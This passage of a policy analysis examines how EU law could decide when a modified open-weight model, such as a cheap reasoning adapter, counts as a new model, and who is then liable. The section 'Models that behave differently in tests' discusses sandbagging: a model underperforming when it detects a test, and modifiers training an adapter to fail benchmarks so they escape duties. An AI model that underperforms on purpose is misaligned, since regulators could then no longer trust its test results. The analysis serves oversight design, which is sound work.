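*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed proposal. It was written for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, but does not represent the Commission's position. The researchers concede that there is no objective point at which a modified model becomes a distinct one. They therefore propose ways to measure how much its behaviour has changed but set no threshold, which they regard as a policy choice. They would use the same measure whoever made the change, whereas the Commission's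 guidelines exempt the original provider.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission drew on the JRC's pool of experts when it wrote the guidelines. It still chose compute as the practical sign of a "significant change".

### Comparing ability profiles

The study's first approach gives both models the same tests and reduces each model's results to a profile of four scores, one for each cognitive domain:

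- attention and search, such as finding the relevant facts in a long text
- comprehension and expression
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction, such as generalising from examples
- quantitative and logical reasoning

The domains come from a companion study, *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), which selects them from a list of 14 to decide whether a model is general-purpose. A regulator could use the same test results for both decisions.

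Both studies use ADeLe (annotated demand levels), a set of more than 16,000 questions from existing benchmarks. A language model uses written rubrics to rate how much of each ability a question demands. To measure reasoning at level 3, the tester uses only questions that demand level 3 reasoning and no higher level of any other ability, since a model might fail the rest for reasons other than weak reasoning. The tested model's reasoning score is the level at which it answers half the questions correctly.

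Burden and colleagues report average scores of 2.85 for Tina's base model, 3.68 for the 7-billion-parameter model in the same DeepSeek series, 3.90 for GPT-4o and 5.33 for OpenAI's o1. They also want to calibrate the scale on people, so that one person in 10^l can solve a problem at level l, or one in 1,000 at level 3. Checking level 5 directly would take about 100,000 people, so they suggest estimating the upper levels from results on easier questions.

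With the two profiles in hand, the regulator needs a single number for the distance between them. If C_o,i is the original model's score in domain i and C_a,i is the altered model's, the two candidates are

L1 = Σ |C_o,i − C_a,i|

L∞ = max |C_o,i − C_a,i|

L1 adds up the changes in all four domains, while L∞ takes only the largest. Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend L1, partly because the distances for successive modifications can be summed as long as the modifications don't undo one another. If one person raises a model's reasoning by 0.5 and the next raises its comprehension by 0.5, the L1 distance from the original is 1.0, but the L∞ distance is still 0.5. L1 would therefore help with chains of small modifications, which the Commission's guidelines have no rule for adding together.

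### A large change in one domain and a small change in all four

The choice of distance can decide which modifier becomes a provider. The figures in this example are invented:

| Modification | Attention | Comprehension | Abstraction | Reasoning | L1 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning upgrade | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Mild general change | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 | 1.6 | 0.4 |

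The recommended L1 distance ranks the mild change higher than the reasoning upgrade. With a threshold of 1.55, the person who made the mild change would become a provider and the person who made the upgrade would not. Yet the upgraded model could solve harder problems. If both models started at level 3 on a scale calibrated on people, the upgraded model could solve half the problems that only one person in about 32,000 can solve, while the mildly changed model could solve half the problems that only one person in about 2,500 can solve.

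Pacchiardi and colleagues reason that general-purpose models are defined by their range, so this ranking gives a broad change more weight than improvement at a few specific tasks. That suits changes in generality, but the Commission's standard also covers capabilities and systemic risk, for which one large jump may matter more. A regulator could set a limit for each distance and treat a change as significant if it exceeded either limit.

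L1 also accumulates measurement error. If each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, testing the same unmodified model twice gives an average L1 distance of about 0.45. Neither distance distinguishes improvement from decline, so making a model worse by 0.4 in every domain also gives an L1 of 1.6. Someone who compressed a model to fit on a laptop might become a provider because the compression made the model worse.

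The published averages for Tina's base model and its 7-billion-parameter sibling differ by 0.83, so their L1 distance over four domains is at least 3.3. The distance for the invented upgrade is less than half that. Tina's own gain would probably be smaller still, since it shrank to a few points on retesting.

### Comparing individual answers

Two models can have the same profile and still answer many questions differently. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore describe a second direct measure, chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), from Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. It compares the probabilities that two models assign to each option in a multiple-choice test:

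CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

The observed agreement, c_obs, is the chance that both models pick the same option if each picks at random according to its own probabilities. For a set D of questions, where p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the two models' probabilities for option o, it is

c_obs = (1/|D|) Σ_x Σ_o p₁(o) × p₂(o)

The expected agreement, c_exp, is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach:

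c_exp = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × (1/|D|) Σ_x 1/(|O(x)| − 1)

Here p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and |O(x)| is the number of options in question x. The first term covers agreement on right answers and the second covers agreement on wrong ones.

The correction is needed because accurate models often agree simply because both are right. Two unrelated models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right on 81 per cent of questions, compared with 25 per cent if each is right half the time. Unlike some older measures, CAPA also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. A score of 1 means that both models always choose the same option with complete certainty, and 0 means they agree no more than unrelated models would.

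This scale is hard to use in a legal test, because an uncertain model scores below 1 even against an exact copy of itself. Suppose a model gives 70 per cent to the right answer and 10 per cent to each of three wrong ones on every question. Its observed agreement with the copy is 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52. The expected agreement is 0.7² + 0.3²/3, which is also 0.52, so CAPA is zero. A rule that treated any model below a fixed score as new could therefore classify an unchanged model as new. To avoid this, the regulator would have to use the original model's score against itself as the baseline, or count only each model's chosen answer, a method Goel and colleagues found less informative.

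Goel and colleagues designed CAPA to study AI models that grade other models. They found that the graders gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. This shows that CAPA measures a real similarity between models, but it doesn't show how much of that similarity a modification has to remove before the model counts as new.

CAPA also fits reasoning upgrades poorly. AIME answers are whole numbers rather than multiple-choice options, and the version of CAPA for such questions is untested. On multiple-choice questions, a reasoning model's probabilities depend on the reasoning chain it has written, so a tester would need to average over many chains. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer ability profiles because CAPA depends more on which benchmarks the tester picks, but they see CAPA as more useful for finding changes in a particular field.

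### Predicting the change from the training

Testing every modified model takes work, so the study's second approach is to predict the change from facts about the modification. Pacchiardi and colleagues list several possible proxies: cost, compute, the amount and variety of data, and the strength of the alteration, such as how many parameters it changed. Each could be measured in absolute terms or relative to the original model. Some proxies don't apply to some modifications. For example, storing weights at lower precision can change a model's behaviour, but the researchers mark cost, compute and data as inapplicable to it in their table.

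The experiments on cheap upgrades suggest that most of these proxies would do badly on their own:

| Proxy | What happened in cheap upgrades |
|---|---|
| Cost or compute | In Khan and colleagues' runs, the same $7.20 recipe clearly improved one base model on AIME and did nothing for others |
| Amount of data | In the s1 experiments, 1,000 chosen traces came within one AIME problem of the full pool of 59,000 |
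| Number of parameters changed | Morris and colleagues got large gains from 13 numbers, while Sehanobish and Lovering got almost none from 10,000 randomly chosen ones |

A combination of measures might work better, especially if it included the base model's prior training. For distillation, the researchers also list features of the teacher model, which the Commission's compute count leaves out.

They propose a five-step protocol to find out which proxies work for a given technique, such as imitation training with LoRA:

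1. Choose the measures that describe the modification.
2. Design experiments that vary them systematically.
3. Run the experiments on several models.
4. Measure the distance between each model's ability profiles before and after.
5. If some combination of measures predicts that distance well enough, convert the threshold for the distance into a threshold for those measures.

As an example, the study outlines a plan to store three older models at 8, 6 and 4 bits per weight and see whether the number of bits predicts the loss of ability. It reports no results from such experiments. It recommends starting with the most popular techniques, since a few of them probably account for most modified models.

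A hypothetical study of reasoning adapters that covered every combination of six base models, four datasets, three training lengths and three random starts would need 216 training runs. At $8 per run, Tina's training cost, the training would cost about $1,700, not including testing. A regulator could easily afford that, though the results might not hold for next year's base models.

Pacchiardi and colleagues are much less hopeful about guarantees. Ideally, a developer could calculate before release the most that a given amount of fine-tuning could change its model. They know of no techniques that can do this and are "sceptical that these could be developed in the near future". Their protocol could at best predict what a fine-tuning technique usually does, so a threshold based on it would still miss unusual runs, including small runs that have large effects, which a better test ought to catch.

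### Adding a scan of consequences

A different proposal, from Hacker and Holweg's *The regulation of fine-tuning*, keeps the compute threshold and adds a check for risk. The paper first considers two simpler rules. One would treat every fine-tuned model as substantially modified until tests show otherwise, which fits the risk-based logic of the AI Act but puts a heavy burden on small modifiers. The other would rely on compute alone, which is clear and cheap to apply but misses changes that use little compute and have serious effects.

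Their compromise is a "compute and consequence scanning" test. The modifier first checks whether the modification used at least a third of the original training compute. Whatever the answer, the modifier then works out what could go wrong, and for whom. This step comes from failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering technique that ranks possible failures by severity, frequency and ease of detection. Either reaching the compute threshold or creating a major new risk makes the modifier a provider, unless there is extensive evidence to the contrary. The heaviest duties apply only if the change concerns systemic risk.

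The Tina adapter falls far below the compute threshold, so whether its modifier becomes a provider depends on the scan. The training data were public mathematics problems and the base model is weak in science, which leaves few ways to cause serious harm. The main worry is that training might have weakened refusals. If a check found no major problem there, the modifier would not become a provider. If someone used the same amount of compute to train a leading open model on software exploits, the scan should reveal a major risk, which would make that person a provider.

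The s1 model is harder to classify. Hacker and Holweg would generally treat distillation as creating an entirely new model, with the full duties of a provider, especially when another company built the teacher model. The s1 developers trained their model on a Google model's reasoning traces, so they could have more duties after a 26-minute run than Tina's developers have after a four-hour one, although neither model seems dangerous. One reason Hacker and Holweg give is that distillation involves a large new training run, but s1 did not involve one. It would be more consistent to treat s1 as light fine-tuning and scan its consequences in the same way as Tina's.

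They also classify reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback as a substantial modification, because it changes how a model weighs competing values. Tina's rewards came from a program that checked answers, which their categories don't cover.

A more basic weakness of the scan is that only reading through the training data and thinking about what might go wrong will not reveal unexpected effects. Hacker and Holweg reject rules based on dataset size because even minimal fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour significantly and unexpectedly, and the same objection applies to the scan. Finding unexpected effects requires tests. Hacker and Holweg recommend running the same tests on the original and modified models and examining the differences, which is easy to arrange for open-weight models because anyone can download the original.

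### Cost for small modifiers

A Commission spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* said that businesses making small modifications should not be "unduly burdened". Testing could easily break that promise, though the computation itself is cheap. If a 1.5-billion-parameter model writes 4,000 tokens for each of ADeLe's 16,000 questions, one pass takes

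2 × (1.54 × 10^9) × (6.4 × 10^7) ≈ 2 × 10^17 FLOP

Testing the model before and after modification takes twice that, or about 70 per cent of the Tina run's training compute by the operations method. This would cost about $6 at the same prices and efficiency. For Amazon's Ergo, which uses 55 billion parameters per token, the two passes would cost roughly $130 to $270 if H100s ran at 5 to 10 per cent of their peak speed. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) also describes a lighter version of the test set, which would cost less.

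The larger burden is the skilled work of setting up the tests, checking that they ran properly, interpreting the results and keeping records that would satisfy a regulator. For a student with a nine-dollar adapter, this could take longer than making the adapter. Pacchiardi and colleagues expect testing to be moderately burdensome unless someone finds good proxies.

Hacker and Holweg would let small firms use a simpler route based on the scan, codes of conduct and documentation templates. A regulator could also test a popular recipe once and publish the result. Anyone who used the same recipe on the same base model could then rely on that result without further tests.

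### Results that depend on the tester

A model's measured ability depends on the prompt, the tools it may use and the number of attempts. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, reinforcement learning nearly doubled the model's score with one attempt per problem but made almost no difference with 256. A regulator could therefore measure the same upgrade as a large change or almost none, depending on how many attempts the test allows.

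A modifier who wanted to avoid becoming a provider could exploit this by searching for the best prompt for the original model and giving the modified one a plain prompt, which would make the difference look small. Burden and colleagues recommend fixing the prompts, sampling settings and tools in advance and publishing the test code. That would stop the modifier from treating the two models differently, but it would not settle how much effort the standard test should involve.

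The right test depends on the purpose of the law. Comparing the two models on a single attempt with an ordinary prompt shows how the modification changes everyday use. Allowing many attempts, or a little extra training, shows whether the modification added an ability that a determined user could not already get from the original. A regulator concerned with misuse should care more about this second test, and by that measure most cheap reinforcement learning runs would not count as significant. Running both tests would cost more, but it would also help show whether the original developer could have found the ability.

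### Models that behave differently in tests

A capable model may detect that it is being tested and perform below its ability. Comparing the original and modified versions reduces this problem, because if both underperform by the same amount, the difference between them stays about the same. The comparison fails if the modification changes how readily the model detects a test or how it responds when it does.

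A modifier could also lower the model's scores on purpose to avoid legal duties, whereas model developers usually want high scores. The ADeLe questions come from existing benchmarks, so someone could train the modified model to fail the harder ones without otherwise changing its abilities. A second cheap adapter might be enough. Burden and colleagues suggest updating the questions regularly, rewording them and running tests in controlled settings with restricted access. These precautions would make cheating harder, but they would also prevent modifiers from running the official test themselves. Modifiers might instead use a public version while the regulator keeps a private one for checks.

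Few people who make cheap upgrades have any reason to go to this trouble. The risk of cheating is greatest with modified versions of the most capable models, because the duties are heaviest there.

### The same abilities with different tendencies

An ability profile measures what a model can do, but not what it tends to do. If training on school mathematics makes a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests, as happened in the *RefusalGuard* experiments, the four scores in its profile may barely change. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that a model's tendencies, and therefore its risk, can change while its abilities stay the same. They suggest adding a profile of tendencies but leave it to future work.

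Several of the same researchers have since made a start. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, point out that more ability is usually better, whereas a tendency can be too strong or too weak. Suppose a model has to choose between $10 for certain, a 50 per cent chance of $30 and a 1 per cent chance of $500. The middle option has the highest average value, at $15. A very cautious model takes the $10 and a reckless one takes the long shot, so only a model with a moderate attitude to risk chooses well. The researchers express this as

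P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − b_l)) × σ(a(b_u − θ))

where θ is the strength of the model's tendency, b_l and b_u are the lower and upper limits of the range that suits the task, a sets how sharply success falls off outside it, and A scales the peak to 1. The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. If there is no upper limit, the last factor disappears and the formula becomes the standard one for an ability.

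The researchers used prompts to shift models from six families in both directions on four tendencies: preferring red or blue, avoiding risk, seeking company and answering without knowing. Estimates of these tendencies from one set of questions predicted behaviour on other tasks, and combining them with estimates of ability gave better predictions than either alone.

This is promising, but a regulator could not yet use it to judge an adapter. The experiments changed tendencies by prompting, not by training, and none of the four tendencies is a willingness to help with dangerous requests. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) adds more traits and annotated questions for future research. For now, a tester could check for the most obvious danger more simply, by sending both models the same harmful and harmless requests and counting the refusals. A large drop in refusals of harmful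 requests could count as a significant change regardless of the ability scores.

### Testing before anyone has a duty to test

A rule based on a test of the model's behaviour would be circular. Modifiers would take on a provider's duties only if their model had changed significantly, and they would have to test it to find out. But nobody could require them to test it until they became providers, so a modifier who never tested could have those duties without knowing it. With a compute threshold, modifiers can work out before training starts whether they will become providers.

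Hacker and Holweg's scan has the same problem unless the law makes it compulsory. They propose lighter duties for modifiers than for full providers. After a substantial modification, the modifier would have to evaluate the risks before release. After a minor one, the modifier would only have to analyse the consequences internally and produce some documentation. They suggest that the Commission set out these duties in a delegated act, perhaps authorised by an amendment to the AI Act. Even the duty for minor modifications would apply to a great many people, and the Commission could hardly check whether they had all done the analysis.

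The Commission could do some of the testing itself, because it can download an open model's weights without the modifier's cooperation. If it found a significant change, the modifier's duties as a provider could begin when the Commission told them so, as happens when it designates a model as posing systemic risk. Modifiers would then not break the law by failing to run a test that nobody had required. This would partly fit how the Commission works now. CADE reports that the AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects these to intensify after August 2026, but discussions wouldn't help with an anonymous uploader.

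The AI Act already allows for measuring a model's abilities. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* notes that the Commission may adopt delegated acts to add benchmarks or other indicators for high-impact capabilities. That power concerns systemic risk rather than modifications, but the same tests could serve both purposes.

The Commission could not test hundreds of thousands of modified models, and would not need to. It could start with widely downloaded modifications of the strongest open models, where even a cheap upgrade might matter. It would never test most adapters for small models, and their makers could keep relying on the compute threshold.

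## Who can be held responsible for a modified open model?

Under the AI Act, the company that builds a modified open model into a product often has more duties than the person who modified it. The original developer is responsible for the model it released, and a hobbyist who trains a cheap adapter usually has no duties.

### From a student's upload to a school

Suppose a student in Lyon spends nine dollars training a mathematics adapter for an open-weight model, then uploads it to Hugging Face for free under an open-source licence. A company in Munich merges the adapter into the base model and sells the result to schools as a tutoring app that marks pupils' work and chooses their next exercises.

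The original developer's duties stay the same. They cover the model as released, and the developer does not have to find or test the student's version.

The student does not become a provider, because the training used far less than a third of the original compute. Even a much larger run might not change that, since the Act covers only models supplied in the course of a commercial activity. A free release can still be covered, because the European Commission lists uploading a model to a public repository as one way of placing it on the market. But the Commission also refers to the *Blue Guide*, under which occasional supply by a hobbyist should not normally count as commercial. The Act therefore probably does not cover the student, but it probably does cover a consultancy that publishes adapters to attract clients. A student who accepts donations or later sells support is harder to classify.

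Hugging Face has no obligations as a provider. In the Commission's example, the provider is the person who uploads a model to someone else's repository, not the host. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosts to let people report illegal content and to deal with the reports, but a mathematics adapter is not illegal content.

The company in Munich is the provider of an AI system. Hacker and Holweg argue that it could also become the provider of the model by putting its own name on it, by analogy with a rule for high-risk systems. They would count "PromptCompany-GPT" as the company's own name, but not "UnicornGPT". The analogy seems weak, because the Act defines a provider as someone who develops a model or has it developed, and this company did neither. The company is more likely to become the model's provider under a different rule. If a developer first releases a model outside the EU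 and clearly excludes its distribution and use in the EU, the Commission treats whoever builds it into a product for the EU market as the model's provider. A company that ignores such an exclusion takes on duties for an entire model that it did not train and may be unable to document.

The duties for systems apply whether or not the model counts as modified. The company must make sure that pupils know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. An app that evaluates what pupils have learned and steers their lessons is probably high-risk. If so, from 2 December 2027 the company would have to manage the app's risks, document it, keep logs, make human oversight possible and complete a conformity assessment. Suppliers of parts for high-risk systems must normally agree in writing what information they will provide, but the Act exempts people who publish open-source components other than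 general-purpose models, so the company cannot count on the student for help.

The school has duties too, as the "deployer" (professional user) of the system. It must follow the company's instructions and assign someone to oversee the app. Some deployers, including public schools, must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before they start using a system. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is collecting comments on a template for this assessment until 15 January 2027.

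| Who | Legal role | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Provider of the original model | Copyright policy and training summary; documentation unless exempt; risk assessment if the model has systemic risk |
| Student | Usually none | Usually none |
| Hugging Face | Host | Handling reports of illegal content |
| Company in Munich | Provider of an AI system | Transparency; the full high-risk duties from December 2027 |
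| School | Deployer | Following instructions and overseeing use; a rights assessment if it is a public school |

This works tolerably well when the adapter ends up in a high-risk product, but badly for an ordinary chatbot. Hacker and Holweg imagine an organisation that fine-tunes a systemic-risk model on hate speech. The organisation has no duty to assess systemic risk if the fine-tuning does not make it a provider. The original developer did not do the fine-tuning, and a chatbot is not a high-risk system even if it mostly produces hate speech, so nobody would have to test the modified model for systemic risk. The same gap exists for a cheap reasoning upgrade that happens to weaken a model's refusals.

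### What open-source providers still owe

A modifier who becomes a provider can avoid some paperwork by releasing the model as open source. The European Commission lists three exemptions, which cover technical documentation for the authorities, information for companies that build on the model, and the EU representative that foreign providers must appoint. A copyright policy and a public summary of training content are still required, because publishing weights reveals little about the training data. None of the exemptions apply to models with systemic risk.

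The conditions require that anyone be free to obtain, use, change and redistribute the model, and that the weights, the architecture and information on usage be public. A research-only licence does not qualify, nor does one that requires a further licence above a certain number of users. The developer may not charge for the model, make users buy support to access it, or offer it only on a site with paid advertising, but may sell optional services.

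The Commission justifies the exemptions partly by the transparency that open release brings. Open release does make the weights transparent, but nobody can tell from an adapter how its maker tested it or what went wrong in training. The information on usage must at least cover capabilities and limitations, which gives the company in Munich a starting point, but the company has to run its own tests to learn anything more.

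A separate exclusion covers open-source AI systems rather than models. It does not apply to high-risk systems, banned practices or systems with transparency duties, so it offers little relief for most chatbots.

### Who pays when a product causes harm

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the revised Product Liability Directive into national law. It covers software, including AI. An injured person does not have to prove fault, but must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage. Courts may presume some of this in difficult technical cases.

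As Hacker and Holweg explain, the Directive covers only death, personal injury, damage to consumers' property and the loss of consumers' data. A pupil who gets unfair marks from the tutoring app has suffered none of these and would have to sue under national law, which usually means proving fault. The Commission proposed a second directive to make such claims easier, but withdrew it.

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then makes it available, becomes its manufacturer for liability purposes, though only for the part affected by the change. Hacker and Holweg want "substantial" to mean the same here as under the AI Act, so that every new provider is also a new manufacturer. But the European Commission states that its guidelines do not apply to liability law, so a court would be free to disregard their one-third criterion. A nine-dollar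 adapter could count as a substantial change under the EU's general product safety rules, which require that the change was not foreseen in the original risk assessment, that it alters the hazard or raises the risk, and that the consumer did not make it.

The student is not liable under the Directive in either case, because it excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The company in Munich is liable for its whole product, including a defect that came from the free adapter. This seems sensible, since the company chose the adapter, could have tested it and can buy insurance.

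If the original developer and the modifier are both businesses, a court may have to decide which of them caused the harm. Hacker and Holweg propose running the same prompts through the original model. If it does not produce the harmful output, the modifier is responsible. If it does so in a statistically significant number of cases, the original provider is responsible. If both contributed, both may be liable for the full damage.

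This test is less reliable when an upgrade draws out an ability the original model already had. Suppose the original model gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in 1,000, and a cheap upgrade raises that to one in ten. A tester who tries 300 prompts on the original has a 74 per cent chance of seeing no dangerous answers, and would then wrongly blame the modifier for introducing the ability. With 3,000 prompts, that chance falls to 5 per cent. Even if the tester finds the dangerous answers, the court has to decide how to divide the blame between the developer who left a rare fault in the model and the modifier who made it common.

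A company may also become liable if it fails to act on a warning. In 2013 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that Google had to act once it knew that its automatic search suggestions were violating someone's rights. Hacker and Holweg expect courts to apply the same rule to companies that offer or modify generative models.

### Making the original developer look ahead

One proposal would require the original developer to assess foreseeable modifications before publishing the weights. The economic argument is that duties should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. Hacker and Holweg make this point in defending a broad definition of general-purpose models, which they say lets one developer act at the source instead of a thousand companies downstream. The developer also knows the model best, and only it can decide not to publish the weights.

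EU practice already does part of this for models with systemic risk. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) asks signatories to consider how they plan to release a model and choose safeguards that withstand attacks such as fine-tuning. When testing the model, they should also try at least as hard to bring out its abilities as a realistic misuser would, which for an open model should include some fine-tuning. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin says the safeguards developers must consider include training the model to refuse harmful requests and opening access in phases, starting with registered users of an online service.

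Neither training a model to refuse requests nor offering it first as an online service does much about modification. Fine-tuning can remove the refusals. Users of an online service cannot alter the weights, so the developer learns how people prompt the model but little about how they would retrain it. The trial period is still useful because the developer can cancel the release before publishing the weights.

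The code is voluntary, and its safety chapter is meant for providers of models with systemic risk. Extending the duty to every open model would be expensive for small developers and would protect few people, since small developers' models are weak. The case for the duty is much stronger for leading open models, whose developers can afford worst-case fine-tuning studies like OpenAI's, though some later upgrades would still surprise them. A developer that takes the duty seriously may also conclude that it should not release the weights, which would be a loss to researchers and to companies that cannot send their data to someone else's servers.

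### Light duties for the modifier

A modifier knows things the original developer cannot, such as what data the training run used and what the new version is for. This is the main reason to give modifiers some duty of their own, even after a small change. For an adapter like Tina, the short record that Hacker and Holweg suggest might list the base model, the problems used for training, and whether the model still refuses harmful requests. The student in Lyon could write this record in an afternoon, and the company in Munich would find it useful.

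The record would take each person little time, but the total would be large. If the makers of 90,000 modified models, a tenth of the number on Hugging Face in 2025, each spent two hours on it, they would spend about a hundred working years in all, nearly all of it on harmless models. Many hobbyists would never hear of the duty. People who train models for crime would ignore it, though theirs are the records a regulator would most like to read. The duty would also have to cover people outside any commercial activity, which would be a large change to a law about products.

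Light duties make more sense for businesses and for modified versions of the strongest open models. These cases involve a manageable number of people, and a missing record alone would give the regulator a reason to ask questions.

### Joint tests and a register

Under Hacker and Holweg's proposal for before-and-after tests, the original developer would test its model and publish the results, and the modifier would repeat the tests on the new version.

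Hacker and Holweg would support the tests with two voluntary collections. In the first, developers would deposit reference copies of their original models, so that a court could later check whether a fault existed before the model was modified. The copies would range from gigabytes to terabytes, which is feasible to store. The EU's existing database covers only high-risk systems and holds descriptions, not model files. If a developer deposited no copy, the law would presume that its model was at fault. The developer could rebut this presumption with documents or by showing evidence to a neutral third party. Hacker and Holweg accept that the presumption would need new legislation.

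The first collection adds less for open models, since thousands of people may already have the original. It would still preserve the exact version if the developer later replaced or deleted the files.

The second collection would record the main features of modified models, which could help companies that do not know what they are using. Hodge (2026), in *Fears grow over companies' use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI*, reports concern among regulators that firms may be unknowingly taking on risks through open-source software that relies on Chinese models. In the United States, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the economy and that much of this use is hard to track.

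A voluntary register would attract modifiers who have a reputation to protect but miss anonymous ones. Companies could make it more complete by refusing to use unregistered models. The risk for open development is that modifiers would eventually have to register to be taken seriously, and a student with one good adapter may not bother to register.

### Platforms and licences

Most hobbyists publish through a few large platforms, so a rule for platforms would reach them without anyone tracking down each one. Hacker and Holweg propose duties modelled on the Digital Services Act, including some moderation, transparency reports and a way to flag harmful models. A platform could also require every upload to name its base model, which Hugging Face already makes easy, and ask for a working contact address.

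A platform would have difficulty knowing what to remove, because an adapter is a file of numbers and a dangerous one looks like a harmless one. Running before-and-after tests on 900,000 small models, at about $6 of computation each, would cost around $5.4 million, not counting the staff to interpret the results. A platform could afford to test popular versions of strong models but would have to rely on complaints for the rest. If it faced penalties for mistakes, it would probably remove too much, and people it turned away could share files elsewhere.

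Adding a licence costs a developer almost nothing. The European Commission allows an open-source licence to restrict uses that would seriously endanger safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as the terms are proportionate and do not discriminate. Developers may also verify users before letting them download a model. A licence can require credit to the original developer and make anyone who modifies the model pass on the same terms, which would help others trace where a model came from.

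But a developer can enforce a licence only against someone it can identify and is willing to sue. The terms would influence the company in Munich, whose lawyers will read them, but would not deter a criminal.

Neither measure removes copies people have already downloaded. A platform can delete a page within minutes of a complaint, which slows the spread of a harmful version and keeps it away from casual users, but anyone who has the file can upload it again under another name.

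### What the Commission can enforce

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and require providers to reduce a risk or recall a model from the market. It can fine them up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can fine a provider just for refusing a request for information, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

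These powers apply to providers, so before using them the Commission would have to find the student and argue that the student's cheap run caused a significant change.

Stan (2026) reported in July, in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, that the unit responsible for enforcing the Act has 36 staff. If 90,000 modifiers each filed a one-page record, and each record took one staff member ten minutes to review, the whole unit would be busy for about eleven weeks. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) describes criticism within the EU of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

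The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. They went to more than 30 companies and covered safety, security and copyright (Mills, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, 2026). Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. The requests target those who develop models or place them on the market, not small firms that build on them (TIC's en la Web, *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act*, 2026).

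The best-known cases since then concern closed models. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations. In November, Uuk reported that the Commission had asked both companies for more details. Neither account mentions an action over a modified open model.

Uuk summarises an open letter asking the EU to follow up its requests with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market. The letter also notes that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and calls for the capacity to check claims about compute. The one-third criterion has the same weakness, because modifiers calculate their own figures. Checking a nine-dollar run would be pointless, but it may be worth checking a company that reports 32 per cent, just under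 the threshold.

The AI Office has also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models. The company in Munich could use that channel if the original developer failed in its duties. The channel would not help with a fault in the student's adapter, because the student has no duties for the AI Office to enforce.

A recall order works well against a company that runs a model on its own servers, because the company can switch the model off. Once the weights are published, an order can stop the official download but little else. Products that use the weights are easier to recall. If the tutoring app proved unsafe, national authorities could order the company to withdraw it from schools, even though the adapter and the base model would remain on thousands of other computers.
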